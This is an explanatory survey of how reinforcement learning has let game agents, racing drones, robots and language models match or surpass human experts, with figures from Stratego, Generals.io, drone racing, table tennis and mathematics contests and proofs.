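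Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion with more titles than any other player. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. If the two had been equally strong, Ataraxos would win at least 15 of 16 decisive games about once in 4,000 matches. Niemeijer knew that the program wouldn't adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and reuse it. But 20 games gave him much less chance to find a flaw than the KataGo adversaries had in training.

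Some of its choices would have been hard to learn by imitating people. It often hid its flag in a back corner, which people consider difficult to defend, and tried some bluffs they consider too risky.

The same approach also worked in Barrage, a faster version of Stratego with eight pieces a side. It won all four of its 50-game series against three of the top four players.

### Generals.io with a simpler method

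The earlier Generals.io bot allows a comparison between imitation learning and the reinforcement learning that followed it. According to a developer's account, *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, many of the 347,000 replays collected for the bot showed both players sitting idle, so a network trained on the full set learned to do nothing. The developers then kept only 16,320 active games that each included a player rated at least 70. A network trained to imitate those games was rated 61 and ranked around 150th.

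Self-play took this bot into the top 100, but careful defenders could easily beat its constant attacks. It reached the top 25 only after the developers added rewards for increasing its land and army, and trained it against a small pool of earlier versions.

The 2026 agent dropped nearly all of this. Straka and colleagues trained it with PPO, a standard policy gradient method, only against the current version of itself. They used no human games, extra rewards or search. After seven days of training on four GPUs, the agent topped the ladder for ten weeks and beat the ladder's two best players.

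The researchers tested which parts of the method mattered:

- **Averaging the network's settings.** The released agent used an average over roughly the last 1,000 rounds of training. After the early stages, this was worth 65 Elo points on average and 32 by the end. The researchers suggest that the average retains skills against older opponents that the latest network no longer meets.
- **Training on fewer moves.** Using only the quarter of moves that turned out most unlike the network's expectations doubled the number of training rounds in a day. Agents trained on a selection of moves ended 150 to 250 points ahead of those trained on all of them. Results for the one-quarter setting varied a lot between runs.
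- **Extra rewards.** Rewards for land and army gave a lead of about 150 points after 24 hours and 90 after 48. With longer training the lead disappeared in two of four pairs of runs but remained large in the other two.

The paper didn't test versions of the agent that used the same amount of computation but started from human games or trained against a league. The agent therefore shows that neither is necessary in Generals.io, though either might still help.

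It had no belief network either, yet it seems to have learned to guess where the hidden enemy base was. Straka and colleagues found that one part of the network focused on particular areas of the map. After the armies had met but before the agent had seen the base, this part focused on the right area in 32% of turns, compared with 1.6% for random guessing.

Other evidence favours simple methods. The developer's account cites a comparison by Rudolph and colleagues. Across more than 7,000 training runs, specialised methods for hidden-information games did no better than well-tuned policy gradients.

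### How much cheaper has it become?

| System | Game | Human games used | Main training hardware | Result against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar (2019) | StarCraft II | Yes | 32 TPUs per agent, 44 days | Above 99.8% of ranked players |
| OpenAI Five (2019) | Dota 2, restricted | No | Up to 1,536 GPUs for network updates, 10 months | Beat world champions 2–0 |
| DeepNash (2022) | Stratego | No | 1,024 TPU nodes, 2–3 months | Third on Gravon |
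| Ataraxos (2025) | Stratego | No | 16 GPUs, 1 week | 15 wins, 4 draws, 1 loss against a four-time champion |
| Generals.io agent (2026) | Generals.io | No | 4 GPUs, 1 week | 189–67 and 32–18 against the two strongest players |

Most of these costs can't be compared because the games differ too much, but two of the systems played Stratego. Sokota and colleagues estimate that training Ataraxos, including its belief network, cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices, against $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash. The DeepNash figure relies on one developer's memory of how long training took, but even a large error would leave a large gap. Ataraxos also needed only about a thirtieth as many games, so the learning method must have improved in addition to computing becoming cheaper.

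Fast simulators account for much of the rest. Straka and colleagues' simulator runs up to 42.8 million turns of Generals.io a second on one GPU. OpenAI had to use the real Dota 2 software and ran each game at about half normal speed. This suggests that a small university team can now train a superhuman player for a game with much hidden information, if the game is easy to simulate quickly and exactly. It is weaker evidence about problems with no such simulator, such as a business negotiation.

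Counting only the final training run also leaves out the work of finding the right method. Once OpenAI had its final setup, it trained a new agent from scratch with about a fifth of the original computation, and this agent won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. The other experiments that Straka and colleagues report used more than four times as much GPU time as their final agent.

### Beyond two opposed players

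All the superhuman results in Stratego and Generals.io come from two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. This structure helps a lot because, in a fair game of this kind, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy will at least break even on average, whatever the opponent does. A self-taught program can therefore do well against people without knowing how they play.

That guarantee does not hold with three or more players, because two opponents can hurt a third even if none of them makes a mistake. Pluribus shows that self-play can still work in practice, at least in six-player poker, where players have little chance to cooperate.

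When players need to cooperate, a program also has to account for what its partners expect. Suppose one group of drivers learns by self-play to keep left and another to keep right. Each group drives safely on its own, but the two groups crash when they meet. Sokota and colleagues' program set records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints, but it played with copies of itself. OpenAI Five's usual teammates were also copies. These results don't show how well such programs would work with people.

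Generals.io has team and free-for-all modes, but Straka and colleagues trained their agent only for one-on-one games. In Diplomacy, where seven players form and break alliances, researchers have deliberately kept self-taught agents close to human play.

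## Does it work for machines in the physical world?

Reinforcement learning works in some sports. It has produced drones that outrace champion pilots and a table-tennis robot that beats some professionals, though the machines often had better sensors than the people. Robots that handle everyday objects still learn mostly from human demonstrations, and reinforcement learning mainly helps them perform the skills they copied faster and more reliably.

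A Go program can play millions of games because each one takes little computation, and the rules are the same in training as in a match. A real drone can't fly faster than real time, and a crash may destroy it. Researchers therefore usually train in a simulator, but no simulator models air resistance, tyre grip or a fading battery exactly. Real sensors also add noise and delay. A policy that depends on something the simulator gets wrong may fail on real hardware.

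### Gran Turismo Sophy

Sony AI's Gran Turismo Sophy avoided most of these problems because it raced in *Gran Turismo Sport*, a video game with realistic car physics. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes the training. The game runs only in real time, so the team used 10 to 20 PlayStations with up to 20 cars on each. The agent received a map of the track and the exact positions and speeds of nearby cars. Ten times a second, it chose how to steer and how hard to accelerate or brake. It earned reward for progress and for passing, and lost reward for leaving the track or hitting walls or other cars.

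Within a day or two, Sophy was faster than 95% of the players in a large database. It then trained for at least nine more days, bringing its total driving time to more than 45,000 hours, or about five years nonstop for a single car. In July 2021, it beat three top drivers in time trials by 0.2 to 1.8 seconds a lap.

Racing in traffic was harder. That month, four copies of Sophy lost a team event to four of the world's best players by 86 points to 70. After the researchers enlarged the network and improved the training, Sophy won the October rematch by 104 to 52. Each event had three races, so the scores are only a rough guide to the difference in skill.

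Self-play alone was not enough, because people drive differently from Sophy. A person may brake slightly early for a corner, causing a car that is following too closely to hit theirs and get a penalty. The researchers added other opponents, including the game's slower built-in drivers. A retired competitive player also helped them choose situations to practise, such as overtaking from another car's slipstream.

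One referee objected in the published *Peer Review File* that people had guided almost every part of the project. Human expertise went into the agent's inputs, its reward, its training courses and opponents, and the choice of which trained network to race. The researchers replied that human judgement was necessary because sportsmanship has no precise definition and people don't drive like the agents used in training. They expect it will also be necessary for any AI system that works closely with people and must respect social norms.

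The objection weakens any claim that Sophy learned entirely by trial and error. It doesn't account for Sophy's speed, though, because nobody gave it expert laps to copy.

Two referees also pointed out that Sophy could respond instantly, which people can't. The researchers argued that this made up for Sophy acting only 10 times a second, while people could adjust their controls 60 times a second. They tested the effect of added delay separately, but Sophy raced without it. J. Christian Gerdes, a referee who works on full-size automated race cars, noted that a car with a large advantage in lap time doesn't need much skill at passing, because once it gets in front it stays there.

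### Why reinforcement learning beat optimal control

To prepare a policy for real hardware, researchers often use domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physics during training. The propellers might be 20% weaker than expected in one run, and the drag 30% higher in another. A policy that copes with all these versions is more likely to cope with the real machine.

Drone racing has become a standard test of reinforcement learning on physical machines. Small four-propeller drones fly through a series of gates, and human pilots steer by live video from an onboard camera. The established alternative to reinforcement learning is optimal control, which calculates commands from a mathematical model of the drone. Usually one program plans a fast path and another keeps the drone on it.

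*Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared reinforcement learning with two forms of optimal control, one that followed a path with fixed timing and one that could adjust its timing along the path. The table gives average lap times and success rates.

| Test | Fixed timing | Adjustable timing | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
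| More realistic simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

All three methods used the simple model for planning or training. When that model was nearly right, optimal control was faster but much less reliable. A path planned for the shortest possible time uses all the motors' power, so the drone has none left to correct an error. In earlier work, a drone whose thrust was capped at a lower level completed every real-world attempt, but took 6.12 seconds a lap.

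The reinforcement learner had no planned path. At each step, its reward was

reward = old distance to the next gate − new distance − 0.01 × rotation rate

A drone that moves from 5.0 to 4.7 metres from the gate receives a reward of 0.3, minus a small penalty for spinning. Crashing subtracts 10 and finishing the race adds 10.

Song and colleagues then tested whether the advantage came from the learning algorithm or from this reward. When trained to follow the planned path, reinforcement learning was less accurate than optimal control, and both performed poorly in the realistic simulator. They also trained two policies with the same learning algorithm and no domain randomisation. The one rewarded for following the path failed in the realistic simulator, while the one rewarded for progress passed every gate. They concluded that reinforcement learning did better because it optimised a better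 objective, not because it was a better optimiser.

The argument against rewarding a drone for staying close to a reference path resembles the argument against imitation. The drone keeps steering back to the path even when a disturbance has made another route better. If it is rewarded for progress instead, it can take the other route.

In June 2022, the researchers raced their policy against three champion pilots in time trials. The pilots had a week to practise and could fly identical drones or their own similar ones. After ten minutes of training on a workstation, the policy set the best lap times. However, it had near-perfect position data from motion-capture cameras around the arena, and it responded faster than the pilots. The result shows superhuman control of a drone, but with sensing that no human pilot has.

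### Racing with onboard sensors

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a system that raced a drone head-to-head against three human champions, including the world champions of two international leagues. Swift won several races against each of them on a 75-metre indoor track with seven gates. During races it worked out its position from an onboard camera and motion sensors, and it gave its drone the same kind of commands as a human pilot does.

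The margin was small. In *On Your Own*, Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues (2025) used the published recordings to calculate best laps of 5.11 seconds for Swift and 5.19 for the pilots. Swift also benefited from motion-capture data, which its developers used before the race to train a correction for errors in its position estimates.

The Abu Dhabi competition of April 2025 removed that help. The organisers supplied the AI teams' drones, each with a single camera and a motion sensor. They banned outside tracking at every stage and didn't let teams measure the track precisely. The race was two laps through 11 gates, each with an opening 1.5 metres wide, in a hall 100 metres long.

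The winner was MonoRace, from Delft University of Technology. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) describe in *MonoRace* how they trained the drone's small control network in simulation. For most versions of the network, they varied most of the drone's physical properties by 40% or more. On the fastest lap, the measured forces often differed substantially from the basic model and sometimes fell outside a 30% range, but the drone stayed stable.

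MonoRace raced three human world champions once each in a knockout and won all three races. It finished the first two in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, while its opponents have no recorded finish. In the final, neither side has a recorded finish. No race therefore has two finishing times to compare, but two of the pilots finished other heats in 19.7 to 24.1 seconds, clearly slower than MonoRace's two times.

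It gave up some safety for speed. The team's most reliable network completed 88% of its 43 flights, though most of the failures came from hardware or development problems. That network's best time was about 23 seconds, no better than the pilots'.

In a counter-case from Bosello and colleagues, a drone that used optimal control and also raced without outside tracking lost head-to-head to a human pilot. The human's best lap took 5.04 seconds and the drone's took 5.60. The pilots flew replicas that carried lead weights in place of the onboard computer and camera, so the weight was equal. The autonomous drone's planned path assumed a maximum thrust of 3.8 times its weight, although the motors could produce about 7 times. This caution is what one would expect from Song and colleagues' experiments, but the track and sensors also differed, so the race doesn't isolate the effect of the control method.

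### Several drones at once

MonoRace came only third when four AI drones raced together, because it had no way to avoid collisions. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained a drone policy for such races against a league of opponents, much as DeepMind did for StarCraft II. The league included older versions of the policy and drones trained by other methods.

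The policy raced Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion, over three laps of Swift's 75-metre track. All the drones were identical and weighed 220 grams each. Schaepper used the usual video feed, while the policy received its own position and its rivals' positions from motion capture.

- **Flying alone:** the policy's best time was 16.07 seconds over 13 attempts, and Schaepper's was 17.11 over 10. Neither crashed.
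- **One against one:** the policy finished all five races. Schaepper completed 53% of the distance on average.
- **Three policies against Schaepper:** over four races, the policies completed 92% of the distance on average and Schaepper 58%. He finished ahead of any of them only once, when two of the AI drones collided and he came second.

Schaepper had finished every solo attempt, and Geles and colleagues suggest that he took more risks because he was behind. The evidence that the system is superhuman is weak, because it comes from nine races against one pilot who had much poorer information about where everyone was.

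Simulated races show more clearly what the league added. When four copies of a policy trained alone raced each other, they all chose the same line, and 85% of races had a collision at the first gate. Drones that had trained only with each other learned to take different lines, but this failed when copies of one of them raced together. League training made drones much safer and slowed them by only 0.03 seconds a lap. The policies trained alone still won the most races despite their crashes, so the league is the better choice only if finishing matters as well as winning.

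### Table tennis

Table tennis is difficult for robots because it leaves little time to react and the ball's spin is hard to simulate. The robot in Google DeepMind's 2024 paper *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* won all its matches against beginners, 55% against intermediate players, and none against the most advanced players.

Sony AI's table tennis robot, Ace, has gone further. In April 2025, it won three of five matches against elite players and lost both matches against professionals, according to Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With and Beat Elite Table Tennis Players*. Between February and April 2026, it played eight current or recently ranked professionals and beat seven of them at least once, according to Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026).

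Only four of the nine sessions had external umpires. In those, Ace won every match against Miyuu Kihara, then 26th in the women's world rankings, and Miu Hirano, a former world number five. It won a third of its matches against one male professional and half against another. Hirano thought it could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men. That is professional level, but not superhuman. Most of the players were also facing Ace for the first time, and a program can look much weaker once opponents have studied it, as KataGo did.

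Reinforcement learning controls Ace's rallies, while a separate search method finds its serves. *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (Mukai, Adodin and colleagues, 2026) describes a custom arm with eight joints that can swing the racket at 22 metres a second. The researchers measured how each joint moves and how long it takes to respond, then built these measurements into the simulator.

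Ace also needed to learn what professionals' shots are like, so Sony AI added shots from real matches to the training and retrained the robot as its opponents got stronger. Ace has depended on access to strong human players, whereas a Go program can generate stronger opponents by itself. Ace's hardware also still limits it, as the professionals produced much more spin than it could.

### Handling objects

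Robots that fold, pour or assemble things usually learn by imitating people who operate them remotely. Remote control is awkward and tends to make people slow and cautious, which limits how well a robot can perform by imitating them. Some tasks are so hard to do by remote control that there are almost no demonstrations to copy.

One solution is to improve the demonstrations. In *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, Song, Mittal and Jain (2026) had an AI coding agent write rules that restrict the operator's commands. One rule keeps two robot hands level while they carry a plate of tomatoes. With these rules, operators' success rates rose from 0% to 70% at moving the plate, from 10% to 90% at standing a marker upright, and from 0% to 90% at pouring wine.

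The robots then learned by imitation, without reinforcement learning, and kept the same rules while acting. They succeeded 70%, 60% and 60% of the time, well above unaided operators but no better than the assisted ones. On the marker task, the robot managed 2.9 successes a minute, compared with 3.9 for assisted operators and 0.5 for unaided ones. Each figure comes from ten trials, so the percentages are uncertain. Like the chess network that copied Stockfish, the robots performed better with a better teacher but did not surpass it.

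The robots in *RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) did outperform the people who taught them. Training began with 804 human demonstrations, collected over 12.5 hours across eight tasks. The robots then made about 7,000 attempts of their own over 85 hours. In most tasks, a person gave the reward by pressing a key when the robot succeeded, and a small penalty for each time step encouraged speed.

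The better of two imitation methods succeeded 68% of the time on average. Reinforcement learning from recorded attempts raised this to 92%, and a final round of live practice raised it to 100% (1,000 successes in 1,000 trials). Most tasks had 50 trials for each version of the policy, so the true failure rate on any one of them could plausibly be up to about 6%. The juicing robot also served customers in a shopping mall for about seven hours without failing.

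The robot pushed a T-shaped block into place 20 times in the time it took the expert who had supplied its demonstrations to do so 17 times and a novice 13 times. Both people worked by remote control rather than by hand, as with the joystick-controlled arm. In tabletop bowling, the robot succeeded in all 25 attempts, compared with 14 of 25 for human players.

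## How far past human experts have language models come in mathematics and programming?

In 2025 language models solved more problems than the best human team at a leading programming contest. In autumn 2026 they proved theorems that mathematicians had wanted for decades, including the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers helped the models get this far, but it is hard to establish how much because the laboratories publish little about how they train their best models.

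### Training on checked answers

A base model already assigns some probability to correct solutions to many problems, because its training text contains a lot of mathematics and code. The usual next step is to give it a problem with a known answer, have it write several attempts, check each one, and train it to make the better attempts more likely.

A common version is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). If G attempts at one problem earn rewards r₁, …, r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

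A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training raises the probability of each token in an attempt if the attempt's advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. The group mean estimates the current policy's expected reward on this problem, and serves the same purpose as J in the example with three actions. GRPO uses this mean in place of the second network that PPO normally trains to make the estimate.

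Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If seven of the eight were correct, each correct attempt would have an advantage of only +0.38, so correct attempts get more weight when they are rare. If the attempts are all correct or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Training therefore needs plenty of problems that the model solves only some of the time.

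The best-documented case is R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, produced it by training its base model V3 with GRPO, without any worked solutions. Training rewarded correct final answers and programs that passed their tests, with a small extra reward for keeping the reasoning separate from the answer. On the 2024 AIME, a 15-question contest for strong American school students, accuracy rose from 15.6% to over 70% during training. It reached 86.7% when the researchers sampled many answers to each question and took the most common one. The model also began to reason at much greater length and to recheck earlier steps.

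R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. So for the released model, R1, DeepSeek started with a few thousand readable examples and then alternated reinforcement learning with more imitation. R1 earned a higher rating on Codeforces, a programming contest site, than 96.3% of human contestants, which is expert level but well short of the best of them.

### AlphaProof and the 2024 olympiad

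A final answer can be right for the wrong reasons, and many problems require a proof rather than a number. One solution is to write proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, so that a computer can check every step. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof to do this by combining a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's algorithm.

Proving a statement in Lean is a bit like playing a one-player game. The position is the list of statements still to prove, and a move is a line of Lean. In a proof that n² + n is always even, for example, the first move might split the problem into two cases, n even and n odd. Lean rejects invalid moves, and after a valid one it returns the statements that remain. The player wins when none remain. AlphaProof's network generates possible moves, a search algorithm explores sequences of them, and each proof that Lean accepts becomes training data for the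 network.

People have written far too little Lean for training on this scale. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes training a Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that this produced 80 million formal statements, or roughly 80 per problem. Some of the translations were presumably wrong, but a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove, and Lean checks the result just as reliably.

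For the hardest problems, AlphaProof kept learning after it had seen the question. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, call this test-time reinforcement learning. The system generates millions of variants of the problem, trains on those it can solve, and then attempts the original with the improved network. Easier variants let the system earn rewards when it gets none from the original, as starting the bases close together did in Generals.io.

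At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the world's best school students, AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of the gold-medal threshold, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached.

The comparison with human contestants makes the systems look stronger than they were. Contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours, whereas AlphaProof needed up to three days for some problems. People also translated the questions into Lean by hand, and the systems solved neither of the combinatorics problems. On the other hand, contestants can earn marks for partial proofs, while the systems earned all 28 of their points from complete solutions.

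### Contest results since then

A year later, at the 2025 olympiad, OpenAI's experimental model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limits and without tools or internet access, Scientific American reports. It solved five of the six problems, and Google DeepMind's entry got the same score.

| Contest | System | Result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 of 42 points | 58 of 609 contestants reached 29 or more |
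| IMO 2025 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind, separately | 35 of 42 points each | 26 of 630 contestants scored higher |
| International Olympiad in Informatics 2025 | OpenAI | Sixth place | 330 contestants |
| ICPC World Finals 2025 | Google DeepMind | 10 of 12 problems | Second place among university teams |
| ICPC World Finals 2025 | OpenAI | 12 of 12 problems | Best human team solved 11 |

The result in the last row is superhuman in the strict sense, because the human teams were the winners of regional contests around the world. But it comes from one contest, and the margin was one problem. OpenAI used two models. GPT-5 solved 11 problems, and an experimental model solved the hardest one. Each human team had three people sharing one computer.

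The programming results give some evidence that reinforcement learning contributed to the improvement. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), El-Kishky, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI compared several of the company's models on Codeforces. GPT-4o, which was not trained to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning, was rated 808, above 11% of contestants. The reasoning model o1, which had this training, was rated 1673, above 89% of contestants. Its successor o3, which had more of it, was rated 2724, above 99.8%.

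OpenAI entered a special version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. Its researchers designed a procedure in which the model wrote thousands of programs for each part of a problem and then chose which to submit, up to the limit of 50 submissions per problem. The model did about as well as the median contestant. On the same problems and with the same submission limit, o3 scored above the gold-medal threshold without that procedure. It often wrote a slow but simple program to check the output of its fast one, a strategy that nobody had programmed. More reinforcement learning seems to have replaced the procedure that people designed, though o3 may have differed from o1 in other ways that OpenAI hasn't described.

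### From contests to open problems

Contest problems have known, usually short solutions, but research problems may not, so a model's success on research problems is less likely to come from recognising a familiar pattern. In January 2026, OpenAI and the start-up Harmonic announced that their systems had solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but TechSpot notes that some mathematicians thought the solution resembled earlier human work. In May, OpenAI resolved a better-known Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture.

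In September, OpenAI solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can ever break down into a singularity, where quantities in the equations become infinite. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes a proof by 10,000 AI agents that this can happen. OpenAI says the work took 88 hours, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. If every agent ran throughout, that is about a century of continuous work for a single agent.

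The agents' independence from human ideas is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems with help from Claude and OpenAI's models, and had a breakthrough on August 15, according to Willison. OpenAI has acknowledged that it turned to Navier–Stokes after hearing that others were doing similar research, but denies seeing any of their work. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had adopted the pair's method. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replied that its model had solved a preliminary problem about the related Euler equations in a completely different way. The final proof did use a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's, Scientific American reports. At the least, people influenced which problem the agents worked on and when.

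Then, on October 6, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 63% of them as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Forty-two percent came with complete Lean proofs. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers and corrected 14 others. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service, which is a tiny fraction of what the Navier–Stokes effort used.

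The model fully solved roughly 6% of the about 4,000 problems it attempted. But it made serious progress on over 300 open problems across most areas of mathematics, which no mathematician could do, however long they had. The release is strong evidence of superhuman breadth but weaker evidence about depth, because a model that tries 4,000 problems will find the ones that happen to suit it.

### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

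One result in the October release does show depth. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the zeros lie in a strip of complex numbers with real part between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that they all lie exactly on the middle line, at 1/2. Earlier proofs had excluded zeros only from slivers of the strip whose width shrinks towards zero. OpenAI's 199-page proof shows that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so the proof rules out a quarter of the strip.

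The result limits how irregular the primes can be. Ignoring smaller factors, the number of primes below x can differ from the predicted number by at most x^(7/8), compared with x^(1/2) under the full Riemann hypothesis. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴, and the new limit on the error there is around 10²¹, compared with around 10¹² under the full hypothesis.

*What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the release, describes how part of the proof places the sum it needs to control in a large family of similar sums, many of which are nearly copies of it. In a simplified example, if the squares of 100 such sums add up to at most 100, one sum could still be as large as 10. But if 25 of them are copies of the target sum, the target's square can be at most 4, so the target can be at most 2. The hard part is proving a low enough limit for the whole family.

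Human mathematicians supplied important tools. Georgia Tech's *Dunn’s Research Contributes to OpenAI’s Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* explains that the proof uses techniques Alexander Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł had developed for a different problem. People also edited a companion paper with a slightly weaker limit, 11/12. OpenAI says this result didn't come from its standard procedure, so it probably took far more than three hours of computation.

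Dunn called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). That sounds like skill generalisation, Abreu and colleagues' term for combining what different teachers know. Even so, in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026), Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that a person who had done this would have earned "an instant Fields Medal", the highest honour in mathematics.

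### The Riemann hypothesis

The full hypothesis was settled six weeks later. When asked to prove it in August, Anthropic's Claude had instead produced a partial result, which raised the share of zeros proved to lie on the middle line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic reports that Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, examined how the work related to earlier research.

On November 20, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis, along with a generalisation to a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes his long account of who did what. By that account, Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting, and he identified the right setting for the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line", he writes.

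Mathematicians had long known how to prove a version of the hypothesis for functions over finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements. One method, by Sergei Stepanov, uses polynomials with zeros at many points, each repeated many times. This repetition, called multiplicity, has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. The new proof imitates multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, which turn a highly symmetrical function of one type into one of another type. Alpöge credits Claude with the suggestion that stunned him most, which was to use about √X lifts for a sum over numbers up to X, or about a thousand when X is one million.

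This looks more like the discovery of a new idea than the quasi-Riemann proof does. However, the division of credit rests on the account of one participant, who works for the company that makes Claude. Still, he has also said that he hasn't mastered large parts of the argument, which a mathematician wouldn't normally volunteer.

He released the proof only in Lean, as about 17 million lines of code containing some 819,000 theorems and lemmas (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). That is probably more Lean code than people had written in total before then. Volunteers compiled all of it, ran several independently written checkers on it, and confirmed that the final theorem uses the standard definition of the hypothesis. The communities that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day.

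Alpöge first said that a version in ordinary prose ran past 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that he later admitted this was a joke and that the true figure was about 60,000. But a readable proof soon followed. Before the end of November, *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) set out the argument in more than 500 pages without relying on the Lean code, following a shorter arrangement by another mathematician, Sernau.

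Few people had expected this in 2026. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050 (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). But AI may not have been as far ahead of people as those dates suggest. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working on a separate proof without AI for over a decade, and he shared a draft of about 900 pages within hours of Alpöge's announcement. By his own account, the draft still had problems. If he fixes them, he will have proved the same theorem alone, though much more slowly.

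### Two theorems about computation

Two more results followed within days. The first, VP ≠ VNP, is related to the P versus NP problem. The determinant of a 2 × 2 table of numbers with rows a, b and c, d is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, too, the two differ only in their plus and minus signs. There is a fast way to calculate the determinant, but nobody had found one for the permanent. The theorem is that no method using only additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of the table's size.

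Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs on November 23, each with a version in Lean. People posed the question and produced decades of partial results. The same-day releases suggest that the proof didn't depend on one mathematician's hint, but one laboratory could also have hurried after hearing about the other, as OpenAI did with Navier–Stokes.

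The next day, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. Multiplying two n × n tables of numbers by the school method takes about n³ steps, and researchers had spent decades lowering the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. With n = 10,000 and ignoring constant factors, the school method takes 10¹² steps, the old record about 3 × 10⁹, and the new method 10⁹. Many experts had expected an exponent of 2 to be possible, and the proof shows that it isn't. The visible human contribution is mostly checking. OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have since proved for themselves that it works, according to Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

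### How much of this is due to reinforcement learning?

The timing of this progress is consistent with reinforcement learning having contributed to it. According to The New York Times, laboratories began to refine their models with reinforcement learning about two years before the Navier–Stokes proof. Models have improved the most in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and current models do much worse at inventing new methods of AI training. But over the same two years, models also became larger, were trained on better data and used far more computation when answering.

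DeepSeek has disclosed the most about how much of its computing went to reinforcement learning. Training R1-Zero and R1 took about 147,000 GPU-hours, including some data preparation, compared with about 2.8 million for the V3 model they started from. That is roughly 5%, not counting earlier experiments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that every company was then spending little on reinforcement learning.

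The share of training computation used for reinforcement learning grew quickly. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it had increased the computation for o3's reinforcement learning by about a factor of ten. In July, xAI said it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale", which suggests a share closer to half. These are loose statements from different companies, and no comparable figure seems to be public for the models behind the 2026 theorems. With its October release, OpenAI published prompts, computing time and summaries of the model's reasoning, but no details of how it trained the model.

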